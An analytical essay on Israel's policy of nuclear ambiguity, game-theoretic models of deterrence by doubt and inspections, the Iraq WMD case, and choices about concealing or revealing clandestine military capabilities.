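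American law is another possible reason for silence. *Rubio Refuses to Address Threat of Israel's Nuclear Weapons*, by Husseini, quotes Archbishop Desmond Tutu's summary of amendments by Senators Stuart Symington and John Glenn, which he said bar US economic and military aid to countries that acquire nuclear weapons. If a president acknowledged Israel's weapons, opponents of the aid could demand that he cut it off. But a group of House Democrats pointed out in 2026 that Congress has exempted India from nonproliferation laws and presidents have issued waivers for Pakistan. A US government that wanted to acknowledge the arsenal could probably deal with the legal problem, but it would need an open vote or a signed waiver, which *amimut*, the policy of ambiguity, makes unnecessary.

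### Vanunu, ministers and jokes

The worst breach came in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the Sunday Times of London photographs and descriptions of the site. Experts concluded from his material that Israel might have hundreds of warheads. Babli's *נתניהו חושף ביקור בכור בדימונה ומאיים על איראן בוועידת הנגב* (2026) recounts that a Mossad agent lured him from London to Rome, where others drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. He was convicted of treason after a closed trial and served 18 years. NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran's nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own* says he is still barred from meeting foreigners.

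Israel more or less confirmed that Mordechai Vanunu's photographs were authentic when it kidnapped and imprisoned him. Yet Cohen (2019) judges in *Israel's NC3 Profile* that the disclosures changed little politically. Foreign experts now agreed that Israel had a small, advanced arsenal, but no Israeli official had said so, and the governments that might have demanded an explanation had mostly decided long before that they didn't want one.

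Careless remarks by ministers pose a different problem, because ministers belong to the government. In November 2023 a radio interviewer asked the heritage minister, Amichai Eliyahu, about dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza, and he answered, "That's one way." Netanyahu repudiated the remark and suspended him from cabinet meetings, and Eliyahu said he had been speaking metaphorically. *Gaza, Hiroshima and the Nuclear Arsenal Israel Will Not Acknowledge* (2026) points out that he sat in neither the war cabinet nor the security cabinet. That made the remark easier to disown than if the defence minister had made it.

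Leaders who do have the authority use euphemisms. Ehud Barak, a former prime minister, has talked in a podcast about who makes decisions on the country's "strategic means". On 14 July 2026 Netanyahu told a conference in the town of Dimona that he had just visited the head of the Atomic Energy Commission at the place where "they make textiles", a reference to the cover story from 1960. In the same speech he threatened Iran with a far more powerful response if it attacked again, and the news site Kikar HaShabbat took the joke as part of the warning. An Israeli prime minister can now use the cover story to allude to the weapons and be understood without acknowledging them.

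### How many warheads

Israel is usually estimated to have about 90 nuclear warheads. Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, attributes this figure to the Federation of American Scientists and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also estimates that Israel has enough nuclear material for as many as 300. Estimates that Cohen compiled for his 2010 book ranged from 60 to more than 400.

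The range is wide because outsiders have to estimate the arsenal from the reactor's plutonium output. That output depends on how much heat the reactor generates and how many days a year it runs, and Ramberg, in *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, says that nobody outside Israel has either number. Israel declared a power of 24 megawatts, while Babli gives outside estimates of 70 to 150. At 150 megawatts, the reactor would make about six times as much plutonium as at the declared power over the same running time. Analysts must then guess how much of the plutonium Israel turned into weapons and how much it holds in reserve. Several organisations arrive at 90, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because they all lack the same data.

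Satellite images can reveal construction at nuclear sites. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that workers at Dimona had dug a pit about 150 metres long and 60 metres wide near the old reactor, and images from July 2025 showed that construction had intensified. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert, told the agency that the new structure was probably a reactor, but that the evidence was circumstantial. Neither Israel nor the White House responded to questions, according to Israel Hayom (2025).

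### Who controls the weapons

No authorised public account explains who in Israel may order the use of nuclear weapons. Cohen has reconstructed the arrangements as far as he can from interviews, memoirs and the few documents available, but he warns that parts of his account are speculative.

Two principles run through it. One is physical separation. After the 1969 understanding, Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, set up a committee to decide what the pledge required in practice. It settled on keeping the weapons unassembled. Civilians from the nuclear agency held the nuclear components, especially the plutonium cores, and the armed forces had the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. In a strict literal sense Israel then had no nuclear weapons, only the means to put them together. (This would not have satisfied Warnke.)

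The other principle is two-tier authority. In 1966 Eshkol revived the Atomic Energy Commission as the public face of the programme and created a secret body, the Minhal Madaii or Scientific Authority, to run the weapons work. One man headed both bodies. The prime minister had the final word on policy, while the defence ministry supervised the secret body from day to day. This worked well enough while Eshkol was both prime minister and defence minister. On 2 June 1967, three days before the Six-Day War, he had to hand the defence ministry to Dayan, just as Israel was assembling its first devices. Officials drafted a one-page document dividing authority between the two men.

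That same week an army colonel, Yitzhak Ya'akov, had a plan ready to fly a nuclear device by helicopter to the eastern Sinai and explode it as a demonstration if Israel faced destruction. He told Cohen in 1999 that his team had improvised almost everything, including the chain of command. Cohen doubts that Israel's leaders seriously considered carrying out the plan.

The arrangement had a harder test in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked. On the second day of the war, Dayan asked Meir to let him prepare the weapons for a possible demonstration, to save time later. She refused. There is evidence that somebody moved nuclear components to air bases anyway, and Cohen thinks Dayan or his aide may have acted without clear authority. Keeping the components separate probably helped, because assembling and moving weapons would have taken hours, which gave ministers time to think. The two-tier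 structure was less reassuring, since it is still unclear half a century later who ordered the components moved.

Israel has since changed much of this. Cohen says it is believed to have fitted its warheads with electronic locks in the 1980s and 1990s, and it abolished the Minhal sometime between 2007 and 2015. Barak said in 2019 that two ministers must still agree on every fundamental decision. But Israel now has submarines that most experts believe can launch nuclear missiles, and civilians cannot easily bring the cores to a submarine on patrol. Cohen does not know whether the submarines carry nuclear weapons, whether those weapons are assembled, or whether sailors or civilians look after them.

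### Is opacity worth keeping?

In *The Worst-Kept Secret*, the 2010 book that Ramberg reviews, Cohen argues that *amimut* is undemocratic and outdated. Parliament never debates the nuclear programme. No law defines the commission's powers, and citizens cannot find out who controls the weapons or what safeguards prevent their misuse. Cohen also thinks the secrecy is dangerous because it shuts out independent experts and encourages groupthink in a country whose leaders misread the signs of war in 1973.

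His history is stronger evidence than the general appeal to democratic norms. Ben-Gurion started the project without telling most of his cabinet, and paid for much of it with money raised outside the state budget. In 1968, as Eshkol's health failed, Israel drifted towards deploying nuclear weapons because nobody decided to stop, and it may never have actually decided to deploy them.

Defenders of *amimut* point to its results. E-International Relations' *Israel's Posture of Nuclear Ambiguity* calls the policy a useful diplomatic fiction. It reduced both American pressure to disarm and demands that Israel join the NPT. It also let Arab leaders, especially in Egypt, tolerate weapons they knew about, whereas an announcement would have pushed them to respond in kind. Ramberg agrees that openness would probably have made Israel's neighbours try harder to get the bomb. He adds that an elected prime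 minister is in charge of the programme and finds little evidence that the secrecy has done harm.

The claim about American pressure is well supported, since documents from 1969 record that the pressure stopped. The claim about Arab restraint is harder to assess. Iraq, Libya and Syria all sought nuclear weapons despite *amimut*, so the case rests heavily on Egypt, which may have had other reasons to hold back. Ramberg's point about harm also has a weakness, because secrecy would hide many possible harms, such as an accident or a minister exceeding his authority.

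Cohen proposes a law that would define the commission's legal status, the prime minister's authority and parliament's oversight, but he stops short of recommending full disclosure. He says Israel could pass the law without formally ending *amimut*. The proposal is sensible and would let Israelis know who is responsible for the weapons. It also concedes a good deal to defenders of *amimut*, since officials would still not have to confirm that the weapons exist.

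### The policy in wartime

Cohen also expected Iran's nuclear progress to force a decision on the issue. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has tested that prediction. On 21 March, Iranian missiles hit the town of Dimona, about eight miles from the reactor, and injured more than 20 people. Iran said it was targeting the nuclear centre in retaliation for an attack on its enrichment plant at Natanz (The Cipher Brief's *How Close the Iran War Came to a Nuclear Disaster*).

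The official silence has come under strain mostly in Washington. On 4 May, thirty House Democrats led by Joaquin Castro wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, asking him to end it. They argued that Americans were fighting beside a country whose nuclear weapons the US government would not discuss, and that Congress could not judge the risk of escalation without being told about them. *Congressman Castro Leads Group of 30 Lawmakers in Demanding End to Ambiguity* (Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro, 2026) lists the signatories, who include both chairs of the congressional working group on nuclear arms control.

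Rubio answered Castro in person on 3 June, before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said he thought most of the world believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, but that the Israelis had "never acknowledged that publicly" (Aydogan, 2026, *Rubio dodges Israel nuclear question, pushes for 'classified' setting*). He called the non-acknowledgment a feature of US foreign policy and offered a fuller answer in a classified session. This was franker than the State Department had been in 1975, but Rubio confirmed nothing, since he reported only what the world believes and left out what the US government knows.

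Israel's position has not changed. ABC Color's *Netanyahu reivindica la capacidad tecnológica de Israel durante visita a centro nuclear* (2026) reports a statement from Netanyahu's office that in September he thanked workers at an Atomic Energy Commission site for ensuring Israel's future and survival. He was there to launch a science programme for secondary-school pupils. In November President Donald Trump said that the United States might stop its military aid to Israel, worth about $4 billion annually, at the end of the year. If he does, there will be less aid to cut off under the sanctions laws, and Washington will have one less reason to stay silent about Israel's nuclear weapons.

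Castro told Rubio he had a more immediate worry, that Congress doesn't know what would lead Israel to use nuclear weapons if it does have them. He might learn what American officials think from a classified briefing, but Iran's leaders, who need the answer more than he does, have to guess.

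## How suspicion deters and how it provokes attack

A government that suspects a rival of having a secret weapon may hold back out of caution or attack out of fear. Its choice depends on how likely it thinks the weapon is and on what it stands to gain or lose. Economists and political scientists have modelled that choice, often with Iraq in mind. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it said that Saddam Hussein's government had weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq had got rid of them years before.

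### Two thresholds

Suppose, using made-up figures, that outsiders put the chance that a state is armed at *p*. An opportunistic neighbour would gain 3 by attacking the state if it is unarmed but lose 9 if it is armed. The neighbour's expected gain from attacking is 3(1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 3 − 12*p*, so it attacks only if *p* is below 0.25.

A more distant power wants nothing from the state but fears its weapons, so it considers a *preventive attack*, one meant to stop a rival from obtaining or completing a capability. It expects to lose 10 if it leaves an armed state alone, and 6 if it attacks, whether or not the state is armed. If *p* is the probability that the state is armed, the power loses 10*p* on average by waiting, so it attacks only if *p* is above 0.6.

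Nobody attacks if outsiders put the chance that the state is armed between 0.25 and 0.6. At 0.4, for example, the state is safe whether it has a full arsenal or none. Proof either way would end that safety, because the neighbour would attack if the state were shown to be unarmed, and the distant power would attack if it were shown to be armed.

The safe range depends on how much the distant power expects to lose by striking. If that loss falls from 6 to 2, perhaps because the distant power has acquired better aircraft, it strikes whenever *p* is above 0.2. The neighbour still attacks whenever *p* is below 0.25, so the state is now in danger at every value of *p*, and between 0.2 and 0.25 both would attack it. The distant power's threshold also falls to 0.2 if the loss from striking stays at 6 but it fears an armed state more, expecting to lose 30 rather than 10 by leaving one alone.

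*A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) describes how President Bill Clinton considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1993 and 1994. His officials estimated that the resulting war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties and cost $61 billion. Clinton offered North Korea inducements instead.

In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites, but they were deep inside the country and the administration wasn't sure it knew where all of them were. It proposed a joint strike to the Soviet Union to reduce the downsides of an attack. The Soviets declined, and the United States decided to accept a nuclear China.

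Israel risked much less in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Saddam responded by giving his nuclear programme more resources and hiding it better, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based largely on captured Iraqi records. Iraq then began enriching uranium in secret, and Israeli intelligence didn't hear about it until 1989. A low-risk strike can therefore make the next one harder, because the target learns what to hide.

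### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

The illustration takes *p* as given, but a state can raise it by arming. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) treats arming as a choice. In its model, a big power has advanced weapons and a small power starts without any. The small power decides whether to invest in a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and burden it very little. Finally, the big power, which can't observe the programme directly, decides whether to attack.

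The payoffs are as follows, with the big power's first in each pair.

| | Small power is armed | Small power is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Big power attacks | *a* − *c*, −*L* + *g* | *a*, −*L* |
| Big power holds back | −*d*, *v* | 0, 0 |

Here *a* is the big power's gain from attacking, which can be negative, and *c* is how much that gain falls if the small power can hit back. The small power loses *L* in an attack, but weapons reduce the loss by *g*. If the big power leaves an armed small power alone, the big power suffers a harm *d* and the small power gets a benefit *v*.

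Each side is unsure what the other is like. The small power is usually "normal" but occasionally "crazy". A crazy state can be rational, but it is more likely to do something like share its weapons with terrorists, so its *d* and *v* are both higher. A normal state's *v* is zero. Inspectors can tell whether a state has weapons but not whether it is crazy.

The big power is one of three types, depending on *a*. A dove has a negative *a* and doesn't want to attack an unarmed state. A hawk gains so much from attacking that it would attack even an armed state of average craziness. An opportunist attacks if it knows the small power is unarmed and holds back if it thinks it faces a normal state with weapons.

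Baliga and Sjöström look for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. In one, *full disclosure*, the small power always invests and lets in inspectors if the programme succeeds. If it refuses inspection, the big power concludes that the small power has nothing, and opportunists attack. In another, *full ambiguity*, the small power never lets in inspectors. A crazy state always invests in this equilibrium too, but a normal one may not.

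Another example, with invented figures that meet the model's conditions, shows why. Suppose the small power loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 2 if it is attacked while armed, and that a programme costs 1.8 and succeeds half the time. The big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 10, but is reduced by 10 if the small power is armed. An armed small power harms the big power by 3 if it is normal and by 13 if it is crazy. One small power in ten is crazy, so the average harm is 4. The big power is then a dove half the time, an opportunist (with a gain between 0 and 6) 30 per cent of the time, and a hawk 20 per cent of the time.

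Under full disclosure, a successful programme cuts the chance of attack from 50 to 20 per cent and the damage from 10 to 2. The small power's expected loss falls from 5 to 0.4, a saving of 4.6. The programme works only half the time, so its expected value is 2.3. This is more than it costs, so the small power always invests.

Under full ambiguity, a hidden weapon can't affect the big power's decision to attack, because the big power doesn't know about it. It only limits the damage if an attack comes. At a 45 per cent chance of attack, a weapon saves 0.45 × 8, or 3.6, on average. A programme that works half the time is therefore worth 1.8, which equals its cost, so a normal small power is indifferent to whether it invests. In equilibrium it invests 37 per cent of the time. If it invested more often, fewer opportunists would attack, and it would have less reason to invest.

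| In the illustration | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal small power invests | Always | 37% of the time |
| Chance that the small power is armed | 50% | 21% |
| Chance of attack if it is armed | 20% | 45% |
| Chance of attack if it is unarmed | 50% | 45% |
| Overall chance of attack | 35% | 45% |

Ambiguity cuts the chance that the small power has weapons by more than half, and with these figures every type of big power prefers it. But ambiguity also leads to what Baliga and Sjöström call mistakes. Opportunists who would gain between 1 and 6 from attacking now attack, although they would have held back if they had known that the small power was armed. Doubt deters only opportunists with gains below 1. In this example, ambiguity leads to more attacks than disclosure does. Baliga and Sjöström show that the small power can be better or worse off under ambiguity, depending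 on how many opportunists of each kind there are.

An unarmed state has an obvious reason to keep inspectors out, but an armed state also has a reason, even though showing its weapons could frighten off opportunists. Where nobody discloses, a state that suddenly shows its weapons looks crazy to the big power, because a crazy state gains more from being left alone with its weapons and so has more reason to show them. The big power then becomes keener to attack than if the state had no weapons at all.

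This reasoning works only where disclosure is unusual. If every armed state lets in inspectors, doing so is no sign of craziness, so full disclosure is also an equilibrium. The model doesn't explain which of the two equilibria a pair of rivals would end up in.

In the illustration, ambiguity is better for every type of big power only if the programme costs between about 1.72 and 1.85. Above that range, Baliga and Sjöström's condition for wanting to arm in full view fails, and the big power gains nothing from tolerating ambiguity. Below it, the small power arms so often even under ambiguity that some opportunists would rather have inspections. Different invented numbers would widen or narrow the range, but they wouldn't change Baliga and Sjöström's general result that ambiguity helps most when weapons are neither so expensive that the small power wouldn't build them anyway nor so cheap that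 it almost certainly would.

### How a demand for inspections can backfire

Baliga and Sjöström then let the big power speak before the small power decides whether to invest. Its message is *cheap talk*, a statement that costs nothing and commits nobody to anything. One might expect the small power to ignore it, but if some opportunists want inspections, there is an equilibrium in which it listens. (In the illustration, this would happen if the programme cost 1.6 instead of 1.8.)

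The big power sends a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, or a conciliatory one. After a tough message, the small power always invests, and it lets inspectors in if it ends up with weapons. After a conciliatory message, a normal small power invests less often and keeps inspectors out. Opportunists in the middle of the range send the tough message to find out whether it is safe to attack, even though this makes the small power more likely to arm.

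Doves and hawks both send the conciliatory message. The information wouldn't change what either does, since a dove won't attack and a hawk will, and both would rather the small power stayed unarmed. The small power therefore can't be sure that a conciliatory message comes from a dove. If there are too many hawks relative to doves, it stops believing such messages and the equilibrium no longer holds. Baliga and Sjöström expect hawks to be rare where nuclear weapons are involved, since hardly anybody attacks a state that has them.

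In the model, the government that demands inspections would attack if they found nothing, which contradicts the usual view that inspections build trust. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the big power can't make a binding promise to leave an unarmed state alone. If it could, the small power could let inspectors in and save the cost of a weapons programme.

### When inspections do better

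Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, accept that doubt about whether a country has nuclear weapons can substitute for having them, but argue that it rarely does. They point out that almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, which would be strange if ambiguity were generally the better choice.

They compare two games in which a strong government faces a weaker one that may want nuclear weapons. The weaker government is either "motivated", meaning it values the weapons for their own sake, or normal, meaning it wants them only if it expects an attack. The strong government worries only about a motivated government having them. It can attack, do nothing, or pay the other side to give up its weapons under verification. In the ambiguity game it can't see whether the weaker government has armed, and in the inspections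 game it can.

Doubt about which weaker states are armed can restrain the strong government. Suppose that a quarter of weaker governments are motivated and arm, while the rest are normal and don't. Suppose also that a strike does the strong government 6 units of harm if the target is armed and 2 if it isn't. If the strong government can't tell them apart, a strike does it 3 units of harm on average and removes a real threat only one time in four, so it will strike only if a motivated state's weapons would do it more than 12 units of harm. With inspections, it knows which states have armed and can strike only those, at 6 units of harm each. If the weapons would do it between 6 and 12 units of harm, doubt keeps it from attacking and inspections make an attack more likely. Normal states may then start to arm because they fear being mistaken for motivated ones.

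Benson and Wen divide the possible cases into six regions, and this is the only one in which ambiguity makes war less likely. Even here, ambiguity suits everyone only if a weapon's value in a war exceeds the expense of building it plus the harm from the attack, and if a motivated state values owning the weapon even more than using it. They suggest that India may have met these conditions before its 1998 nuclear tests.

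In the other regions, inspections lead to no more war than ambiguity does, and sometimes to less. They can help most when the strong government is very worried and the weaker one badly wants the bomb. Under ambiguity, both types of weaker government arm and the strong government attacks. With inspections, neither type arms if the damage from an attack would outweigh the weapon's benefits, because the strong government would see a violation and be willing to strike.

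In their 2010 chapter, Benson and Wen argued that ambiguity helps a state extract payments. Their main example was North Korea, whose erratic statements about its programme preceded the 1994 Agreed Framework, in which the United States promised it reactors and oil. The 2012 comparison undercuts that argument, because the strong government is at least as willing to pay when it can check what it is paying for, and in some cases it pays only then.

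This case for inspections is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the number of regions in a diagram does not show how many real disputes fall into each. Second, the strong government in Benson and Wen's model never wants to attack a state that it knows is unarmed, because it would suffer the losses of a war and gain nothing. The model therefore contains no opportunists, and a state that proves it has no weapons is completely safe in it. Baliga and Sjöström's model is the better guide for a state whose main worry is an opportunistic neighbour.

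### Did Saddam bluff?

Iraq is the standard example of what one of its generals called "deterrence by doubt". It used chemical weapons against Iran during their 1980–1988 war. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made sanctions relief conditional on disarmament and sent in inspectors. Iraq secretly destroyed its remaining weapons that summer and kept no proof. It stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998 and let them return in late 2002. The United States invaded the following March.

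The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, tried to explain why Saddam had not cleared up the doubts. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the volume of the group's Duelfer report that covers his aims, concludes that he wanted sanctions lifted but was afraid of looking weak to Iran. He believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and deterred American forces from marching on Baghdad in 1991. By the mid-1990s Iraq had essentially no significant stocks left, but Saddam thought the inspectors' inconclusive findings made Iran hesitate, and proof that he had disarmed would have removed that protection.

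The evidence for a deliberate bluff is thin, even in the Duelfer report. It rests largely on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution. One of them, Saddam's close adviser Ali Hasan al-Majid, said Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, and a former minister said he never talked openly about bluffing. Iraqi leaders also thought an Iranian invasion was a long-term danger rather than an immediate one.

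Historians who have worked through Iraq's captured records mostly reject the idea that Saddam used doubt about his weapons as a deterrent. Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, reports that scholars have found no sign of such a strategy in millions of pages. Iraq had told the world for a decade that it had no banned weapons. Saddam told his own officials the same thing, assuring them in a closed meeting in the late 1990s that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". The general who spoke of deterrence by doubt later retracted the claim and said that Western news reports had influenced him.

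*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers a different explanation. After 1991, Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal about their past programmes. Admitting more made sanctions less likely to end, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam also had trouble getting officials to carry out his orders. Even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, they kept behaving as if they had something to hide, according to a Belfer Center notice for a seminar Braut-Hegghammer gave.

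Iraq had caused much of this problem itself. In 1991 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, told a scientist preparing a declaration to leave out anything that inspectors didn't already know. At one site where Iraq had worked on uranium enrichment, officials stripped the building, removed the topsoil and built a replica with no traces of uranium. Iraq tended to admit things only when inspectors had evidence of them, so each admission confirmed that it had been lying.

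In August 1995 Kamil defected to Jordan and began telling inspectors what he knew. Iraq responded by hiding boxes of weapons documents on Kamil's chicken farm and tipping off the inspectors. The CIA later judged that Iraq was genuinely trying to come clean while saving face, and that large-scale concealment ended that year. But the documents revealed biological weapons work that the UN hadn't suspected, which led Western analysts at the time to conclude that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

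Some of the behaviour that looked most suspicious had innocent causes, or at least causes unrelated to weapons. In 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN about intercepted orders to clean a site before inspectors arrived. Iraqi records show that officials were worried about residue from a programme that had ended long before. Helfont also describes Gregory Koblentz's work on the Special Security Organization, which had hidden weapons in the early 1990s but whose main job was to protect Saddam from coups. Inspectors wanted access to the organization to understand the earlier deception. Saddam refused because American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams and was trying to overthrow him.

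*Sanctions with Inspectors* supports much of Braut-Hegghammer's account but puts more blame on Washington. Iraqi leaders had little reason to cooperate once they believed sanctions would stay whatever they did. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons, and a 1998 law made it US policy to remove Saddam. He told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

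The archival explanation is better supported than the theory that Saddam was bluffing. He repeatedly and truthfully announced that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, which would be an odd way to deter Iran. He may still have welcomed whatever doubt remained, and he was secretive enough that the records might not show it, but there is little sign that it drove his decisions.

### What Iraq means for the models

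If the Duelfer report is right, Saddam wanted Iran to think he might be armed, but wanted the United States to think it unlikely enough that an invasion wasn't worthwhile. He considered an American invasion very unlikely and failed to see how much the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed American attitudes. Americans had become more afraid of leaving Iraq alone, which lowered the threshold for attack, so a level of suspicion that had been safe became dangerous without any change in Iraq. Baliga and Sjöström's model can't represent both audiences because it has only one big power. They suggest adding others in future work.

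If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq is a poor example of deterrence by doubt. In both models, an unarmed state can prove it is unarmed by letting inspectors see everything, and it stays ambiguous only by choice. Iraq did let inspectors in, but its disclosures made the inspectors more suspicious. Benson and Wen treat Iraq as an imperfect case because it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. They suggest that Washington may have regarded Iraq's obstruction as no better than refusing inspections. That helps explain the American response, but their model still assumes that inspectors can see whether a state has armed.

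The two accounts also imply different policies. A leader who bluffs to deter a neighbour might stop if someone credibly promised to protect him from that neighbour. A leader who has disarmed but can't prove it needs a credible promise that honesty will bring relief. In either case, more threats alone would probably not have resolved the doubts about Iraq.

Iraq may also not test the models, because the level of suspicion may not have decided whether the United States attacked. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists. The hegemony school holds that it invaded to preserve and extend American dominance.

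Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who take the security view, argue on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the war's main aim was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. A reply on the same blog objects that Saddam deliberately obscured his programmes and didn't try to prove that they had ended. That objection is persuasive for the early 1990s but much less so for the years after 1995, given what the captured records show.

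If the hegemony school is right, the United States was a hawk in Baliga and Sjöström's sense, and proof that Iraq had disarmed would not have prevented the war. Hawks in their model don't ask for inspections, because the results wouldn't change what they do, yet the United States pressed for inspectors to return in 2002. A hawk might do that to win over allies and voters, whom neither model includes.

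## Choosing what to reveal about a secret weapon

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power can show inspectors its weapons and still have them afterwards. That is true of nuclear bombs, since knowing about a bomb does little to stop it. But many weapons depend on a flaw that the other side could repair if it knew about it. If an army learns that a rival can break into its missile software, for example, it can fix the software. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) calls this kind of weapon a *clandestine capability*, a military capability that loses much of its value once an adversary knows enough to counter it.

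A secret weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it, but it may stop working if the rival understands it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the first problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks, but a rogue American general attacks before the Soviets have told anyone about it. The real Soviet Union fielded its own version, Perimetr, and failed to disclose it for some time, according to Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*.

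Merely claiming to have the weapon may not help. When the Soviet ambassador in the film describes the machine, another American general dismisses it as "an obvious commie trick". A demonstration would be more convincing, but it would give the rival's engineers something to study.

Secrecy can also make a weapon less useful in war. In the 1860s the French developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, so secretly that they had few chances to work out how best to use it, and it made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Even classified American war games include certain secret capabilities that one wargamer described to Green and Long as "magic pixie dust". Many players learn only that these capabilities exist and will work.

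### What makes a weapon safe to show

Green and Long think the choice of what to reveal depends mainly on whether the owner has another way of doing the same job and how quickly and cheaply the rival could fix the weakness. Long set out the combinations of these two variables in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 podcast from International Security.

| | Rival can fix the weakness easily | Rival would need a long time |
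|---|---|---|
| Owner has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on how long the fix would take |
| Owner has substitutes | Depends on how much the owner would miss it | Reveal |

CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme, is an example of a capability that a state would conceal. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed it in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The United States didn't tell the Soviets about it, and they could probably have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily if they had known.

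The Reagan administration faced the opposite conditions in 1983, when it released radio intercepts after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007. The intercepts exposed Soviet lies about the incident, but they also revealed that the Americans could listen to low-level Soviet voice traffic. However, the United States had other ways of collecting intelligence, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets. Green and Long offer their theory only as a possible explanation of this decision, and the CANOPY WING story is an allegation, so these cases illustrate the theory but are weak tests of it.

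Mahnken's other considerations include how much the rival cares about the capability and how soon the owner could field something better. An owner whose replacement is nearly ready can accept losing the current version.

The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. In a major war, Long says, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it can reveal a capability to make a rival back down, but the rival may then fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. The state gains something lasting only if it secures a political concession before then. Green and Long therefore expect revelation to be most useful in long peacetime rivalries, where it can influence what the rival builds.

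### Hunting Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main historical case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The US Navy was very good at this in the 1960s. Tracking the submarines was also one of the few ways Washington could get warning of a Soviet plan for a major war. American officials kept the capability secret because they thought the Soviets could counter it fairly easily, for example by making their submarines quieter.

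The Soviets found out anyway from a spy ring in the US Navy led by John Walker, while the American public remained unaware. Until then, Soviet missile submarines had operated close to the United States. According to Long, the Soviet navy responded to the leak by building missiles with much longer ranges and keeping the submarines nearer home, where it could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track them.

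By the 1980s, American officials were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, even if they knew a good deal about how the Americans detected their submarines. Chiefs of naval operations and others began to discuss this detection capability publicly, including in testimony to Congress. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial power too high to climb.

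This sequence fits the theory, because officials became more open once they thought the Soviets couldn't easily respond. But the Soviet move towards home waters might have happened without the Walker leak. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, doesn't mention Walker and attributes the move to longer-range missiles, improving Western methods and an old Soviet preference for defence.

American officials had also made some revealing public statements before the 1980s. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst would infer from such statements that Soviet missile submarines were targets. The statements revealed what the Navy intended to do, which is less sensitive than how well it could do it. Long judges that the later disclosures were "fairly effective", but their effect is hard to isolate because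 Soviet leaders were reacting to many American programmes at once.

Rivals and other states can also copy a capability instead of countering it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long. Neither of Green and Long's main variables measures the risk directly, because a weapon can be hard to counter but easy to copy. The United States developed its B-1 bomber openly, partly to make the Soviets spend more on air defence, and Mahnken notes that the B-1 influenced the design of the Soviet Tu-160 bomber.

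The more of a weapon's design its owner reveals, the greater the risk that others will copy it. Learning that its submarines are easy to find doesn't teach a navy how to find anyone else's. A government that reveals a flaw in widely used software takes a bigger risk, because others can exploit the same flaw against its own computers.

### Showing the effect and hiding the method

Holmes objects that states can reveal some aspects of a capability while concealing others. A navy, for example, can let rivals know it can hit ships from several hundred miles away but keep the sensors and fire-control system secret. Green and Long also recommend partial disclosure, combined with deception about how the weapon works.

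Governments can reveal a capability without formally announcing it. In 2015 Russian television "accidentally" broadcast a drawing of a nuclear torpedo during a report on a meeting with President Vladimir Putin. China's missile test ranges have realistic mock-ups of American bases in Japan. Satellites can photograph the mock-ups, and Mahnken counts them as a deliberate display. Hints like these are easy to disown, but for the same reason rivals may not believe them.

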